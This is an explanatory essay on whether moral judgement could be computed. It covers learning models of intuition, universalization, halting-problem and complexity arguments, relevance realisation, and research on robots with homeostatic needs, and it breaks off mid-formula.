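As an example with invented numbers, suppose a girl's parents punish her whenever she pushes another child. Each punishment is worth −10, α is 0.5 and Q starts at 0. The first punishment moves Q halfway from 0 to −10, which is −5. The next prediction error is −10 − (−5) = −5, so Q falls by half of that, to −7.5. A third punishment takes it to −8.75. Further punishments would bring Q closer to −10 in smaller and smaller steps.

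Years later, she hears about the push case. If each life counts for 1, she can work out that pushing the man would save a net four lives. This calculation does not change Q, because the rule needs a new r and she has only heard about the case. Pushing still has a value of −8.75, so she feels torn. If she actually pushed the man and received a reward of 10, Q would rise to 0.625. She has no history of punishment for turning switches, so in the switch case she relies only on the result of planning.

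Rats can show the same persistence. Under some conditions, a hungry rat trained to press a lever for food keeps pressing it even after being fed until it loses interest in food. In humans the two methods are less separate than the example of the girl suggests. Cushman cites evidence that advice from others and information about rewards people could have had also change model-free values. The brain probably has a third, Pavlovian system, which reacts reflexively to rewards and threats and may cut planning short when an imagined option leads to something awful.

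Cushman's own experiments give the theory some support. He and his colleagues asked people to perform pretend violence, such as shooting someone with a fake gun. Although the participants knew these acts were harmless, their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched someone else perform them. In another study, people said how upset they would feel about various events. Those who would be more upset by acts such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to condemn sacrifices in moral dilemmas, even when they answered the two sets of questions two years apart. How upset they would feel at seeing a footballer break his leg predicted their moral judgements weakly or not at all.

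Cushman's account changes Greene's dual-process theory by dropping the contrast between emotion and reason. Both of its systems combine information with value, but one attaches value to actions and the other to outcomes. Planning also needs something like affect to motivate a choice, because someone could know that five is more than one and still have no preference for saving five people.

Ayars (2016) doubts that model-free learning can explain moral judgement. People learn to avoid many things, such as touching hot stoves, without thinking them wrong, so a moral judgement must involve more than a low Q. There is also little evidence for one of the theory's central predictions, that people with different histories of reward and punishment judge differently. Finally, model-free learning can explain why intentions matter so much only with extra assumptions, whereas Mikhail's diagram already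 includes intentions.

An agent that had only stored values would also respond poorly to reasons, however good its habits were, and this matters for responsible agency. Suppose the nurse's alarm came only from a low Q for injecting drowsy patients, and the syringe held an antidote to the opioid. The aversion would remain even though the reason against injecting was gone, just as the rat keeps pressing the lever after it has lost its appetite.

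### Asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it

Some judgements fit neither account well. One person who skips an election almost certainly doesn't change the result, and few people find staying at home upsetting. Yet many think it is wrong, and explain why by saying something like "imagine if everybody did that". *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) presents a mathematical model of this reasoning.

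They tested it with a story about 20 people who fish in a lake on holiday. A new hook would let each of them catch far more. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook. In one version, none of the others is interested. In the other, all 19 would like to use it but have decided not to because they worry about the fish. Either way, John knows that no rule forbids the hook and that nobody else will use it, so he would do no harm. Even so, 76% of participants found it acceptable for him to use the hook when the others were not interested, but only 44% did when the others wanted to use it too.

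On this model, people imagine everyone having permission to do something, which is different from imagining everyone doing it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but it is fine for everyone to feel free to become one, because most people don't want to. The model therefore compares U(0), how well things would go if nobody used the hook, with U(nᵢ), how well they would go if all nᵢ interested people used it. The probability that someone judges John's act acceptable is

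P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β)).

Here τ sets how strongly the difference in outcomes affects the judgement, and β sets a general leaning; a higher β makes approval less likely. With the invented values τ = 2, β = 0 and U(0) = 0, P is about 0.73 if general permission would improve outcomes by 0.5, and about 0.12 if it would make them worse by 1.

Levine and colleagues tested whether participants had instead inferred a norm against the hook from the others' restraint. In this version, everyone else refrained out of loyalty to traditional fishing methods. 93% of participants accepted John's using the hook when no number of hooks could harm the fish, but only 51% did when more than five would wipe the fish out. The others behaved the same way in both cases, so a norm could not explain the difference. In another version, John ran a tour boat and would have profited whatever happened to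 the fish. Participants still objected more when the fishermen were interested in using the hook, so they were not thinking only of John's interests.

In a further experiment, each participant judged John's act for several different numbers of interested people. 55% accepted it every time and 18% rejected it every time. The other 27% varied their answers, and their approval fell mostly where the number of interested people passed the point of harm.

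Levine and colleagues fitted the formula only to the answers of this 27%. It fitted better with people's own estimates of the consequences than with an idealised curve, scoring 609 against 621 on the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better. Both scores are for versions of the universalisation model, so they do not show that it beats its rivals. A separate test did favour it over an explanation by norms. The sample was also selective, since half of the 700 recruits were excluded for failing the control questions. The model describes about a quarter of the remaining people on one kind of problem, and Levine and colleagues do not claim that people mainly judge this way.

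It is also unclear how much of this is intuition. When the researchers asked a separate group why John's act was wrong, 86% endorsed the explanation that the outcome would be bad if everyone did it. They may have consciously reasoned that way, or they may have recognised a good justification afterwards, as Haidt would suspect. Although the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought such reasoning usually required philosophical training, children aged four to eleven objected more often to an act in Levine's simplified stories when everyone else wanted to do it too. However, most of the children who heard both versions gave the same answer to each.

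### Whether people should trust their intuitions

Knowing how an intuition arises might help people decide when to trust it. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Greene compares the moral mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are emotional reactions, which come from evolution, culture and personal experience. They work well on the kinds of problems that shaped them. When none of these sources has given people enough experience of a problem, Greene thinks it would take a miracle for the automatic setting to be right, and that people should rely more on deliberate reasoning, the manual mode. The girl's aversion to pushing illustrates his worry, since she learned it from punishments that had nothing to do with trolleys.

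The philosopher Peter Railton is more optimistic. In *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale* (2014), he treats affect as a flexible learning system that tracks risks and benefits and corrects itself when its predictions are wrong. Such a system can become well calibrated, so that the strength of a feeling matches how good or bad the prospects are. People have a lifetime's experience of families and secrets, so their unease about Julie and Mark could be a sound estimate of risk, even if they cannot put it into words. This experience may also help with a strange new problem, since parts of the problem may be familiar.

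Greene and Railton agree that experience can make intuitions reliable, and disagree mainly about how far its lessons apply to new problems. But the reliability of intuitions also depends on who or what corrects them. A nurse who misjudges a dose may soon see the patient's breathing fail. JoJo, the dictator's son, presumably won his father's approval by being cruel. His feelings could match his training perfectly and still be morally terrible, so evidence that affect learns well does not show that it learns what is right.

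Selim Berker attacks a different part of Greene's case in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009). On his reconstruction, Greene argues that deontological intuitions respond to whether a harm is "up close and personal", which makes no moral difference, so people should disregard them. Berker objects that brain scans support neither premise. The claim that closeness makes no moral difference is a moral judgement, which people have to reach by thinking about cases. Psychologists can learn which features of a case affect people's verdicts just by varying the features and asking.

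Berker also doubts that people are responding to closeness. In a case by the philosopher Frances Kamm, five people sit on a giant turntable in the path of a trolley. A bystander can save them by pushing the turntable round, but the turntable will crush someone standing next to it. The harm seems personal, yet many people think the push is permissible.

Greene accepts that science cannot supply the moral premise, but replies that it can reveal what people are responding to, which they may not endorse once they know. The finding about bodily force is a good example, because few people would say on reflection that killing someone by hand is worse than killing him by remote control. Berker seems right that the scans add little here, since the finding came from asking people about different versions of a story. But this kind of psychology can still give people a reason to distrust an intuition.

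### What Chai and Railton say about affect in artificial agents

If affect is a learning system, an artificial agent could perhaps have something that does the same job. Chai and Railton list seven capacities that make up basic agency, including having goals, planning, and learning from the difference between expected and actual outcomes. They count affect among the further capacities of more sophisticated agents. They think that chatbots have no affect and imitate traits such as supportiveness only shallowly. They leave open whether artificial agents would need emotion to solve as wide a range of problems as humans do.

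Chai and Railton do see a danger in AI agents lacking the emotions that evolution favoured in humans because they help people get along. AI agents start from scratch, though they learn from data that humans produced. Chai and Railton do not think designers can make up for this with rules alone, because applying a principle takes skills that nobody can write down as rules and that agents acquire through practice. They therefore recommend giving the "upbringing" of AI agents as much attention as that of children.

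However, Chai and Railton do not think an agent needs moral emotions before society can hold it to norms. The law already regulates companies, which can pursue goals, break rules and be harmed by fines without moral emotions of their own. An AI agent could likewise lose resources or freedom of action, and they say such losses function as punishments when it learns. In Cushman's terms, a penalty would supply a negative r, which could teach the agent to avoid an act. But the rat and the antidote show why the penalty might not teach it to recognise when the reason for avoiding the act no longer applies.

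### Predicting a judgement and being competent to make it

Haidt contrasted intuition with conscious reasoning, but computation does not have to be conscious. If any of these models is roughly right, an intuition is the part of a completed computation that a person notices. Intuition and computation are then compatible, and evidence that people judge mainly by intuition would not rule out a machine judging in the same way.

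But a model of a judgement need not have the competence it models. Levine's formula gives the chance that someone will approve of John's hook, but a researcher must supply the number of interested people and a value for each outcome. The formula contains nothing about why a lake without fish would be bad for anyone. It would calculate a probability in the same way if the researcher entered a gang's profits instead of the fishermen's welfare. Even a perfect fit would support only the same-verdicts claim, that some program could give the same verdicts as competent people, and only for problems of this kind.

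The model-free learner is a harder case because a program that runs Cushman's update rule does more than describe an aversion. It acquires a stored value that steers it away from an act. If affect is whatever guides learning and choice in this way, the program has a simple form of it. But if affect must also be felt, a Q of −8.75 may represent an aversion without being an emotion.

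## Three arguments that no program could judge right and wrong

Mikhail, Cushman and Levine each modelled one part of moral judgement. A more general argument, independent of their models, is that a program could reproduce all of it. The nurse's verdict comes from physical processes in her brain and body, and computers can simulate physical processes, such as the weather or the strain on a bridge, as accurately as a task requires. A detailed enough simulation of the nurse, given the same sights and sounds, would therefore reach the same verdict about the slow-breathing patient.

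Critics mostly dispute the step about simulation. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) relies on the Church–Turing thesis, which computer scientists accept. It holds that a *Turing machine*, Turing's simple mathematical model of a computer, can compute whatever any algorithm can. But it does not follow that everything in nature behaves like an algorithm, and some theorists deny that living organisms do. Small rounding errors might also make the simulated nurse diverge from the real one, but this matters less because the sensible version of the same-verdicts claim only requires verdicts within the range that competent people give.

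Simulating an ability is not always the same as having it. The philosopher John Searle pointed out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, but a simulated calculator really does add. *ETHICA EX MACHINA* (Sanz, 2020) draws on *functionalism*, the theory that a mental state is defined by its role in a system, whatever the system is made of. If functionalism is true, the simulated nurse would have beliefs and concerns, so her moral competence would be real, like the calculator's addition. People who think that competence requires a living body will say that hers is no more real than the simulated rain. The simulation argument does not show which view is right, so it supports the same-verdicts claim but not the sufficiency claim.

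The simulation is still a better candidate for having the competence than a lookup table, because it would copy the nurse's method as well as solve her problem. The table solves the problem by a completely different method. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves from the algorithm it uses, and both from the hardware that runs the algorithm. Nobody knows whether a computer could run such a simulation in the minute she had.

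### Yudkowsky's view that "right" refers to a computation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, makes the stronger claim that the word "right" refers to the output of an idealised computation, which takes in the facts of a situation and returns what someone should do. Arithmetic works in a similar way. Someone who has seen a floor 23 tiles wide and 47 tiles long can work out at home that it has 1,081 tiles, and other people who do the calculation will usually agree. A calculator that shows 1,083 is wrong, even though it obeyed the laws of physics, because the correct answer is the product of the two numbers, whatever a device displays. Similarly, people can realise that an act was wrong just by thinking about it later, and they often reach the same conclusion separately, though they can also all be mistaken.

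On this view, two people may disagree about an act because of a mistake in reasoning or fact, or because they are running different computations, in which case they mean different things by "right". JoJo's values might still favour cruelty after any amount of reflection. If "right" as he uses it refers to the output of his own values, he and his victims do not really disagree about what is right. If it refers to a computation he shares with them, Yudkowsky needs to explain which one it is and why it applies to JoJo.

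The thesis also does not imply that morality is computable. Yudkowsky's idealised process can revise itself, and nothing guarantees that the revisions will end. Even if they always did, the process might take too long for any person or machine to complete.

### The argument that no rulebook is complete

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argued that nobody can write down everything a virtuous person knows. A kind person reliably notices what kindness requires. McDowell thought that however carefully someone turned this sensitivity into rules, applying them mechanically would be plainly wrong in some cases. The ward's painkiller rule is a crude example. The hospital could add an exception for slow breathing, and an exception to that exception for a syringe that holds an antidote, but it would have no reason to think the list was complete.

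McDowell drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is going on in the same way as before. The teacher can explain further, but the pupil could misread the explanation too. People who add correctly get the same results because they share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way, which a formula alone cannot supply.

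Jonathan Dancy defends *particularism*, the view that moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles, in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). He argues that a fact can be a reason for an act in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to him, but not if he stole it from a library. Defenders of principles can reply that the real principle is to return things to their rightful owners, but that has exceptions too, such as Plato's example of a friend who goes mad and asks for his weapons back. Sanz similarly argues that fixed rules for robots will always be incomplete because nobody can anticipate every situation.

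If McDowell and Dancy are right, moral judgement is not codifiable, but it could still be computable. Nobody has managed to state rules that separate every handwritten 4 from every handwritten 9, yet a *neural network*, the kind of program behind language models, can learn from examples to tell them apart. The trained network computes its answers, but its numbers are not principles that anybody could state and apply. Similarly, Passamonti (2024) observes in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* that people may be unable to read the moral knowledge a machine learns from experience, although it runs on a Turing machine. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, recommends developing moral machines "bottom-up", with close attention to the human practices in which they will work.

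Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith gave a further reason for doubt in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases in ways that others accept. They argue that this would be impossible if the cases had no pattern in common. A network might be able to learn the same pattern. McDowell's supporters can reply that only someone who shares human concerns can see the pattern, so a network could match people's judgements on every past case and still go wrong on the next one, like the pupil at 1,000. Experiments can test whether this happens.

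The incompleteness of rulebooks is therefore a good objection to the same-verdicts claim only if the program must consist of rules people could write down. It also gives some reason to doubt sufficiency. McDowell's kind person sees why the situation calls for help, but a network might learn to give the same verdict without learning why it is right.

### The argument from the halting problem

Some people argue that moral judgement includes problems that no algorithm can solve. They rely on Turing's proof that no program can solve the *halting problem*, which is to work out whether any given program would eventually stop on any given input. Suppose a program H could always do this correctly. A programmer could then use H to write another program, D. When D receives the text of a program, it uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. D then runs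 for ever if H answers yes, and stops if H answers no.

When D receives its own text as input, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so no program like H can exist.

The argument connects this with morality through an imaginary generator that would supply a village with free electricity. The generator runs a program P, and if P ever stops, the generator releases a gas that kills someone. Switching it on is wrong if P will stop and permissible if it won't. A judge who got this right for every possible P would solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so no program can be a perfect moral judge. Mathematicians call this kind of argument a *reduction*, because it turns a problem already known to be unsolvable into the new one.

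This example only works if a death counts however late it happens. If the generator will rust away within a century, a program could settle the matter by running as many steps of P as the generator could perform in that time. The program would eventually finish, though it might take far too long to be useful.

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) gives a reduction that doesn't depend on distant harms. An engineer with a villainous past, who claims to have repented, has written software to control a railway switch. She has handed over all the code, and a robot is holding her while it inspects it. If the software would never send a trolley into a group of workers, the robot should release her and let her install it. If some sequence of input signals would make the software do so, the robot should keep her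 in custody. One choice is clearly right, and the code determines which. She also promises that the software always finishes in a time roughly proportional to the length of its input.

The halting problem still arises, even though her promise means the software never runs for ever. Take any program B, and suppose the engineer's software runs B for n steps when it receives a sequence of n signals. If B stops within those steps, the software sends the trolley at the workers. Otherwise it chooses the safe track. The software always finishes promptly, but some sequence will kill the workers if and only if B eventually stops. A robot that always judged the engineer correctly could therefore solve the halting problem. A robot that only tried longer and longer sequences would eventually identify every guilty engineer, but it could never establish that an engineer was innocent.

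Passamonti applies the halting problem to the moral machine itself. In his example, a military drone has to deal with an enemy using human shields. The drone might search for an answer forever, and no "Moral Checking Machine" could always predict whether it would find one, but Passamonti thinks a human operator would always decide.

This argument is weaker than Englert's. Turing proved that no single checker works for every program, but a particular program can still be predictable and certain to stop. An engineer could give the drone a timer that makes it hold fire if it has no answer after ten seconds. The drone would then always reach a decision, though it could be wrong, as a human operator could.

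Englert's mathematics is sound, but it implies little about moral competence. Englert and colleagues make no claim about human judges, who seem to face the same limit. For example, a conjecture from 1742 holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. A short program could search for a counterexample and stop if it found one, but more than two centuries of work by mathematicians failed to establish whether it would ever stop. If the village generator had been running that program, nobody in all that time could have known whether the generator was safe, but that would not have meant they lacked moral competence. The reduction shows that no single method can work for an unlimited range of cases, but any real judge meets only finitely many, and a lookup table could in principle cover those.

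A program could also refuse to answer when it is unsure. It could spend an hour looking for a dangerous sequence of signals or a proof that there is none and, if it finds neither, report that it cannot tell. Such a program would always stop and never give a wrong verdict, though Turing's result implies that it would have to refuse in some cases. A refusal could keep an innocent engineer in custody, but that results from the way Englert and colleagues set up the case. Outside their story, the robot could release her without installing her software. They themselves recommend that producers of intelligent machines supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. There may be no general way to find such proofs, but checking a finished one is a mechanical task that always ends.

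Another reply is that duty depends only on the available evidence. Englert and colleagues describe a case that supports this, in which someone shoots a villain who is trying to turn a switch and send a trolley at some workers. The shooter does not know that rust has jammed the switch. The shot does needless harm, but few people would blame the shooter. The engineer's case is harder, because the robot has all the code, which logically settles the answer, but no reliable way to work that answer out. So the reply succeeds only if duty depends on what an agent can work out in the time available. That is plausible, since people do not blame a doctor who has only a minute for missing a conclusion that would take a century to reach.

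Englert and colleagues admit that the troublesome cases may be rare and contrived. They also worry that governments will use the theorem to excuse war crimes by autonomous weapons. That would be a bad excuse, because proving that every program gets some case wrong does not show that any particular killing was unavoidable. The theorem refutes the same-verdicts claim only if competence means getting every possible case right, and it does not bear on sufficiency.

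### The argument that moral decisions take too long to compute

Stenseke asks how quickly the work of making a moral decision grows as the problem gets larger. Computer scientists usually call a problem of size n tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. If the number of steps grows like 2ⁿ, it will eventually exceed any such power.

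A consequentialist machine compares outcomes and picks the best. Stenseke starts by assuming that it has an oracle, an imaginary device that instantly gives the moral value of any plan. Steps in a plan can interact, so the machine can't always value a plan by adding up the values of its steps. For example, an opioid and a sedative might each be safe for a patient but together kill him. To be sure of finding the best plan, the machine may therefore have to consult the oracle about every combination of steps. If it can either take or skip each step, n steps give 2ⁿ plans.

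| Yes/no steps | Possible plans | Time at a billion plans a second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.001 seconds |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 1 second |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 60 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years |
| 80 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 million years |

Stenseke does the same calculation for 60 salad ingredients and mistakenly gives 37 billion years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more steps in the same time. The order of steps often matters too. For example, checking for an allergy is useful only before an injection. Twenty steps can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, so considering them all at the original speed would take about 77 years.

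Real agents have no oracle, and predicting outcomes is also difficult. Stenseke cites proofs that calculating exact probabilities in a network of causes is intractable in general, and that approximating them can be too. Dividing attention is another problem. A kindergarten manager may have fewer babysitters than children, who may misbehave when unwatched, and a nurse with many patients faces a similar problem. Finding the best way to divide attention in such cases is intractable in general, and so is finding a way that is guaranteed to come close. If an agent sees only part of its situation and plans over an unlimited future, finding the best policy is undecidable, like the halting problem.

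In 2005, researchers built a program called Jeremy, named after Jeremy Bentham, to calculate how much pleasure or displeasure an action was likely to cause. Sanz objects that an action has endless possible consequences, so a machine can only partly compute utilitarianism. But utilitarians need not calculate before every act. Stenseke notes that Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick treated their principle as a standard for judging acts and not strictly as a way of making decisions.

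Following rules looks easier, because a machine that has stored an action for each kind of situation only has to look it up. Stenseke reports a 2020 study by Lindner and colleagues in which checking whether a plan was permissible took time proportional to the size of the problem under deontological principles but was intractable under utilitarian ones. Still, a stored rule helps only if the machine recognises the situation correctly and the rule gives the right action every time.

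Finding good rules can also be intractable. Suppose we want rules that nobody would gain by breaking while everyone else follows them. Traffic lights work this way, since a driver who ignores a red light risks a crash. Efficient methods can find such a set of rules for many kinds of situation, but finding the set that benefits everyone most is usually intractable. Stenseke suggests that moral rules may work better as rules of thumb that give decent results with little computation.

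Virtue ethics emphasises practical wisdom, which people gain from experience, so Stenseke treats it as a problem of learning. A machine that has already learned what to do in a situation can act at once, but it may need a huge number of examples first. Suppose it is choosing among |H| possible rules, one of which is exactly right. It wants a probability of at least 1 − δ that the rule it picks will be wrong in at most a fraction ε of cases. If new cases come from the same source as the examples, it is enough to see

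n = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

examples. As an illustration, suppose again that 40 yes-or-no facts settle what to do on the ward, and set ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. If the machine assumes that the right rule is a checklist, in which each fact must be present, must be absent or doesn't matter, there are 3⁴⁰ possible rules and about 970 examples are enough. If it assumes nothing and considers every possible way of assigning yes or no to the 2⁴⁰ combinations of facts, the formula gives about 15 trillion examples. That is more than the 1.1 trillion rows in the complete table, so the machine might as well memorise the table.

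Learning from a realistic number of examples therefore requires assumptions, and Stenseke points out that moral assumptions need justifying. The checklist assumption, for instance, rules out the same fact counting for an act in one case and against it in another, which Dancy thinks can happen. Stenseke also warns that these theoretical results may have little bearing on practice, because neural networks often learn much better than current theory can explain.

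### Why people and machines need shortcuts

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that designers should aim for the best that limited resources allow. If human thinking is also computation, perfect moral humans are impossible for the same reasons. Stenseke's *Moral Tractability Thesis* holds that human moral thinking has to stay within realistic limits of computation. It implies that a moral theory meant to guide people should not require them to compute more than they can.

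One objection is that morality usually requires only a permissible act, not the best possible one. Stenseke replies that someone must then say how far from the best is acceptable. That is a fair demand when a choice could save either 50 lives or 100. But the nurse can know that withholding the dose and sending for a doctor is permissible without comparing it with 10¹⁸ other plans.

Most of these results also concern the worst case, and many real problems have a structure that makes them easier. If 60 steps fall into six groups of ten, and steps in different groups don't affect one another, a planner can solve each group separately. That takes 6 × 1,024 = 6,144 comparisons instead of about 10¹⁸. So intractability is a serious objection to the tractability claim only if the program must find the best plan in every case. The nurse reached a good verdict within a minute, so a physical system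 can do at least that well.

Any agent with a minute to decide has to ignore most of its options. People do this partly through intuition, which brings a few options to mind and makes some of them seem wrong, perhaps by looking up stored values, as Cushman proposes. Machines also take shortcuts: a chess program abandons unpromising lines of play, and a language model does only a limited amount of arithmetic before it produces each word. A computer with a hard problem and little time would have to judge much as people do, without working through all the alternatives.

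Shortcuts rely on regularities in familiar cases, so they can fail in unusual ones. Slower reasoning can catch some of these failures, because checking a proposal is often much easier than finding the best one. Checking a plan against 50 easily tested rules takes 50 tests, however many other plans there are. Checking that it is the best of 10¹⁸ plans could require comparing it with all the others. Formal checks on intuition therefore take far less computation for limits that people can state, such as never giving a fatal dose, than for a principle such as doing the most good.

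## Whether caring about anything requires a living body

Someone has to decide which facts and steps matter before a program can build a table from 40 facts about a ward or search through plans of 60 steps. Nobody had made that choice for the nurse, but she noticed the patient's breathing among the hum of the lights and the pattern on the curtains. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue in *Naturalizing relevance realization* that no algorithm can work out for itself what matters, and that living things can because they have to keep themselves alive. If they are right, a program could at best imitate the nurse's concern for her patient. Anyone who thinks that concern is part of moral competence would have a reason to deny that machines could be morally competent.

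### The argument from relevance

Jaeger and colleagues borrow a distinction from the statistician Leonard Savage. In a *small world*, such as a game of chess, someone has defined in advance what can happen and what the options are. In a *large world*, clues are scarce and ambiguous, new situations keep turning up, and few problems are clearly defined. Organisms live in a large world, while algorithms, on their view, work only in small ones.

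An agent in a large world must pick out what is relevant before it can reason. Jaeger and colleagues call this *relevance realisation*. It turns an ill-defined problem ("something is wrong here") into a well-defined one ("would another dose stop this patient's breathing?") that logic or calculation can address.

Jaeger and colleagues give several reasons why an algorithm cannot take this first step. Nobody can list every feature of the world that might matter. Relevant features also share no property that a program could test for, since breathing matters in one case and the label on a syringe in another. A program that searched for them would first need to know where to look, which is the same problem again. Rules of thumb don't help, because an agent has to recognise what kind of situation it is in before it can choose a rule. A programmer can end this regress by supplying the categories,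 but then the programmer, not the program, has worked out what is relevant. They think the same is true of programs that learn, because a person sets the learning target.

Even bacteria treat some things as relevant. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from poison, with no awareness of doing so. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that relevance realisation is not algorithmic.

Their explanation of how organisms do it relies on *autopoiesis*, or self-production, an idea from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. A cell makes the large molecules it consists of. Some of them maintain its membrane, which controls what enters and leaves, and this keeps conditions inside the cell suitable for making more molecules. Each process depends on the others, and if this cycle stops, the cell dies. A candle flame also keeps itself going for a while, but it isn't autopoietic because it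 doesn't make its own wick.

A cell therefore has a goal that nobody gave it, to keep itself going, and things around it are good or bad for it depending on whether they help. Jaeger and colleagues trace all motivation to the fragility of living things. They think a system that could not perish or suffer damage would have no reason to do anything. They add that people can choose the right action only if they care about something, and that no machine will ever understand what makes life precious. Jaeger (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, likewise denies that artificial "agents" are, or ever will be, proper agents.

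### From "not listed in advance" to "not computable"

The weakest step is the inference that no algorithm can handle cases that nobody can list. An algorithm doesn't need a list of the cases it will meet. Long division works on numbers nobody has written down, and a network that tells 4s from 9s can read handwriting its designers never saw. Jaeger and colleagues could answer that these programs have a fixed kind of input, digits or pixels, whereas entirely new sorts of thing can become relevant to an organism. But the nurse's eyes and ears sent her brain the same kinds of nerve signal that night as on any other, only in a new pattern. If her senses can distinguish only finitely many signals in a lifetime, some algorithm would respond to all of them as she does, even if it were only an impossibly large lookup table. That algorithm wouldn't explain how she picks out what matters, but it would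 mean that the same-verdicts claim can hold even in a world whose contents nobody can list.

The regress would rule out organisms too, because if every choice of what is relevant required an earlier choice of where to look, they could never get started. The bacterium's inherited machinery reacts to sugar without any earlier decision about whether sugar is relevant. Jaeger and colleagues themselves call such reactions evolved habits, which came from trial and error over many generations. A program can also run a process it did not choose. The remaining difference is that a programmer supplied the program's process and natural selection supplied the bacterium's, which is a difference in history rather than in what an algorithm can do.

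Jaeger and colleagues also appeal to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. They suggest that if people cannot completely formalise mathematics, there is little reason to expect them to formalise the world. This is only an analogy. An organism can stay alive without proving every truth about its surroundings, and a program can do its job without proving every truth about arithmetic.

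The biologist Robert Rosen made a more specific argument. In his model of a cell, every process that makes something is itself the product of another process in the cell, and he concluded that no algorithm could capture this circle completely. Other researchers have since simulated his model in the lambda calculus, a formal system that can compute exactly what a Turing machine can. Jaeger and colleagues accept this result but reply that the issue is whether anyone can completely formalise a cell, not whether a cell is computable. They point out that a physical cell has to build its own parts, while the simulation only calculates. This difference is real, like the difference between a rainstorm and a simulated one. It may count against the sufficiency claim, but it doesn't show that the program would give different answers.

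In an undated review, also headed *Naturalizing relevance realization*, a blogger objects that Jaeger and colleagues consider only computation as Turing described it. The blogger suggests that life is *hypercomputation*, which means computing what no Turing machine can. This accepts their main point, that relevance realisation isn't algorithmic in the ordinary sense, and hypercomputers exist only in theory.

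In *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?*, Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands (2026) take the possibility of non-algorithmic minds seriously, but they don't think self-production establishes it. An organism has to respond consistently to its surroundings or it will fall apart, and an algorithm can describe any consistent pattern of response. They discuss Bittorio, a simulated ring of simple cells that Varela and his colleagues used as an example of an autonomous system. Some sequences of outside disturbance make Bittorio switch from one stable pattern to another, and others don't. Its own organisation therefore determines which events make a difference to it, and every step is computable. Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands think Bittorio still lacks something that beings with minds have, though they admit that nobody can say what it is.

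Rodriguez-Vergara and Husbands conjecture that living things might exploit some small physical process that no algorithm describes. In one of their examples, engineers used a search method modelled on evolution to design transistor circuits that steered a robot by sight. The circuits depended on subtle electrical effects in one particular chip. They worked worse on another chip, or even on another part of the same one, and algorithms based on a detailed analysis of them failed to reproduce their behaviour. This shows how hard it can be to find an algorithm for a physical system, but it isn't evidence that none exists. As they acknowledge, nobody has shown that anything in nature is undecidable, because the existing proofs all rely on some form of infinity, such as unlimited precision.

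They want a non-algorithmic process mainly because they see no room for real decisions if each state of a system follows mechanically from the last. But a random event in the nurse's brain would not make her decision any more her own. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, her responsibility depends on whether the process behind her decision would have responded to different reasons, and a computable process could do that.

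So the argument from relevance doesn't show that computers can't pick out what matters. Language models often pick out the morally relevant facts in a written case, although the writer has already chosen which facts to include. The claim about motivation is harder to dismiss, because a program might find everything relevant to its users' goals and still have no goals of its own.

### Machines with needs of their own

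According to Jaeger and colleagues, the most basic norm for any organism is that "the right thing to do is what keeps me alive". They admit that nobody fully understands how this norm connects to other norms. Bacteria follow it, but nobody blames them for what they do. The nurse was concerned about someone else's survival, and some people give up their own lives for others. Even if all caring began with staying alive, an agent would need something more to care about a patient.

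Some engineers agree that need is a source of motivation but deny that the need has to be biological. *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), by Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, argues for building machines with needs of their own. *Homeostasis* means keeping internal conditions, such as energy or temperature, within the range needed to survive. A thermostat also keeps a room within a range, but a cold room doesn't harm the thermostat. In later work with Naoto Yoshida, Man calls an agent *vulnerable* if its condition affects its ability to maintain that condition. For example, a robot is vulnerable if it moves more slowly as its battery runs down, and so finds it harder to reach the charger. In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, treat vulnerability as a route to empathy, hoping that a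 machine that can be harmed could come to respond to harm to others somewhat as it does to harm to itself.

Jaeger and colleagues would say that such a robot's goals still come from outside, because a designer decided what it needs. But a baby didn't decide to need milk either; that need came from natural selection. Their better reply is that the robot doesn't make the parts that give it needs. But it is unclear why making one's own parts should matter so much. A man with failed kidneys depends on a dialysis machine to clean his blood, and he may care about staying alive more than ever. Jaeger and colleagues could point out that the rest of his body still produces itself, but they would then have to explain what self-production contributes to caring that dependence on one's own condition does not.

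### When simulated agents share food

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, tested whether agents with needs would learn to help each other. Their agents learn from reward, and the reward at each step is

r = β(D_now − D_next),

where D measures the agent's need, meaning how far it is from its set point, and β is a positive constant. An agent therefore earns reward by reducing its need. To *couple* an agent to its partner, Yoshida and Man redefined its need as

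D = D_own + w × D_partner,

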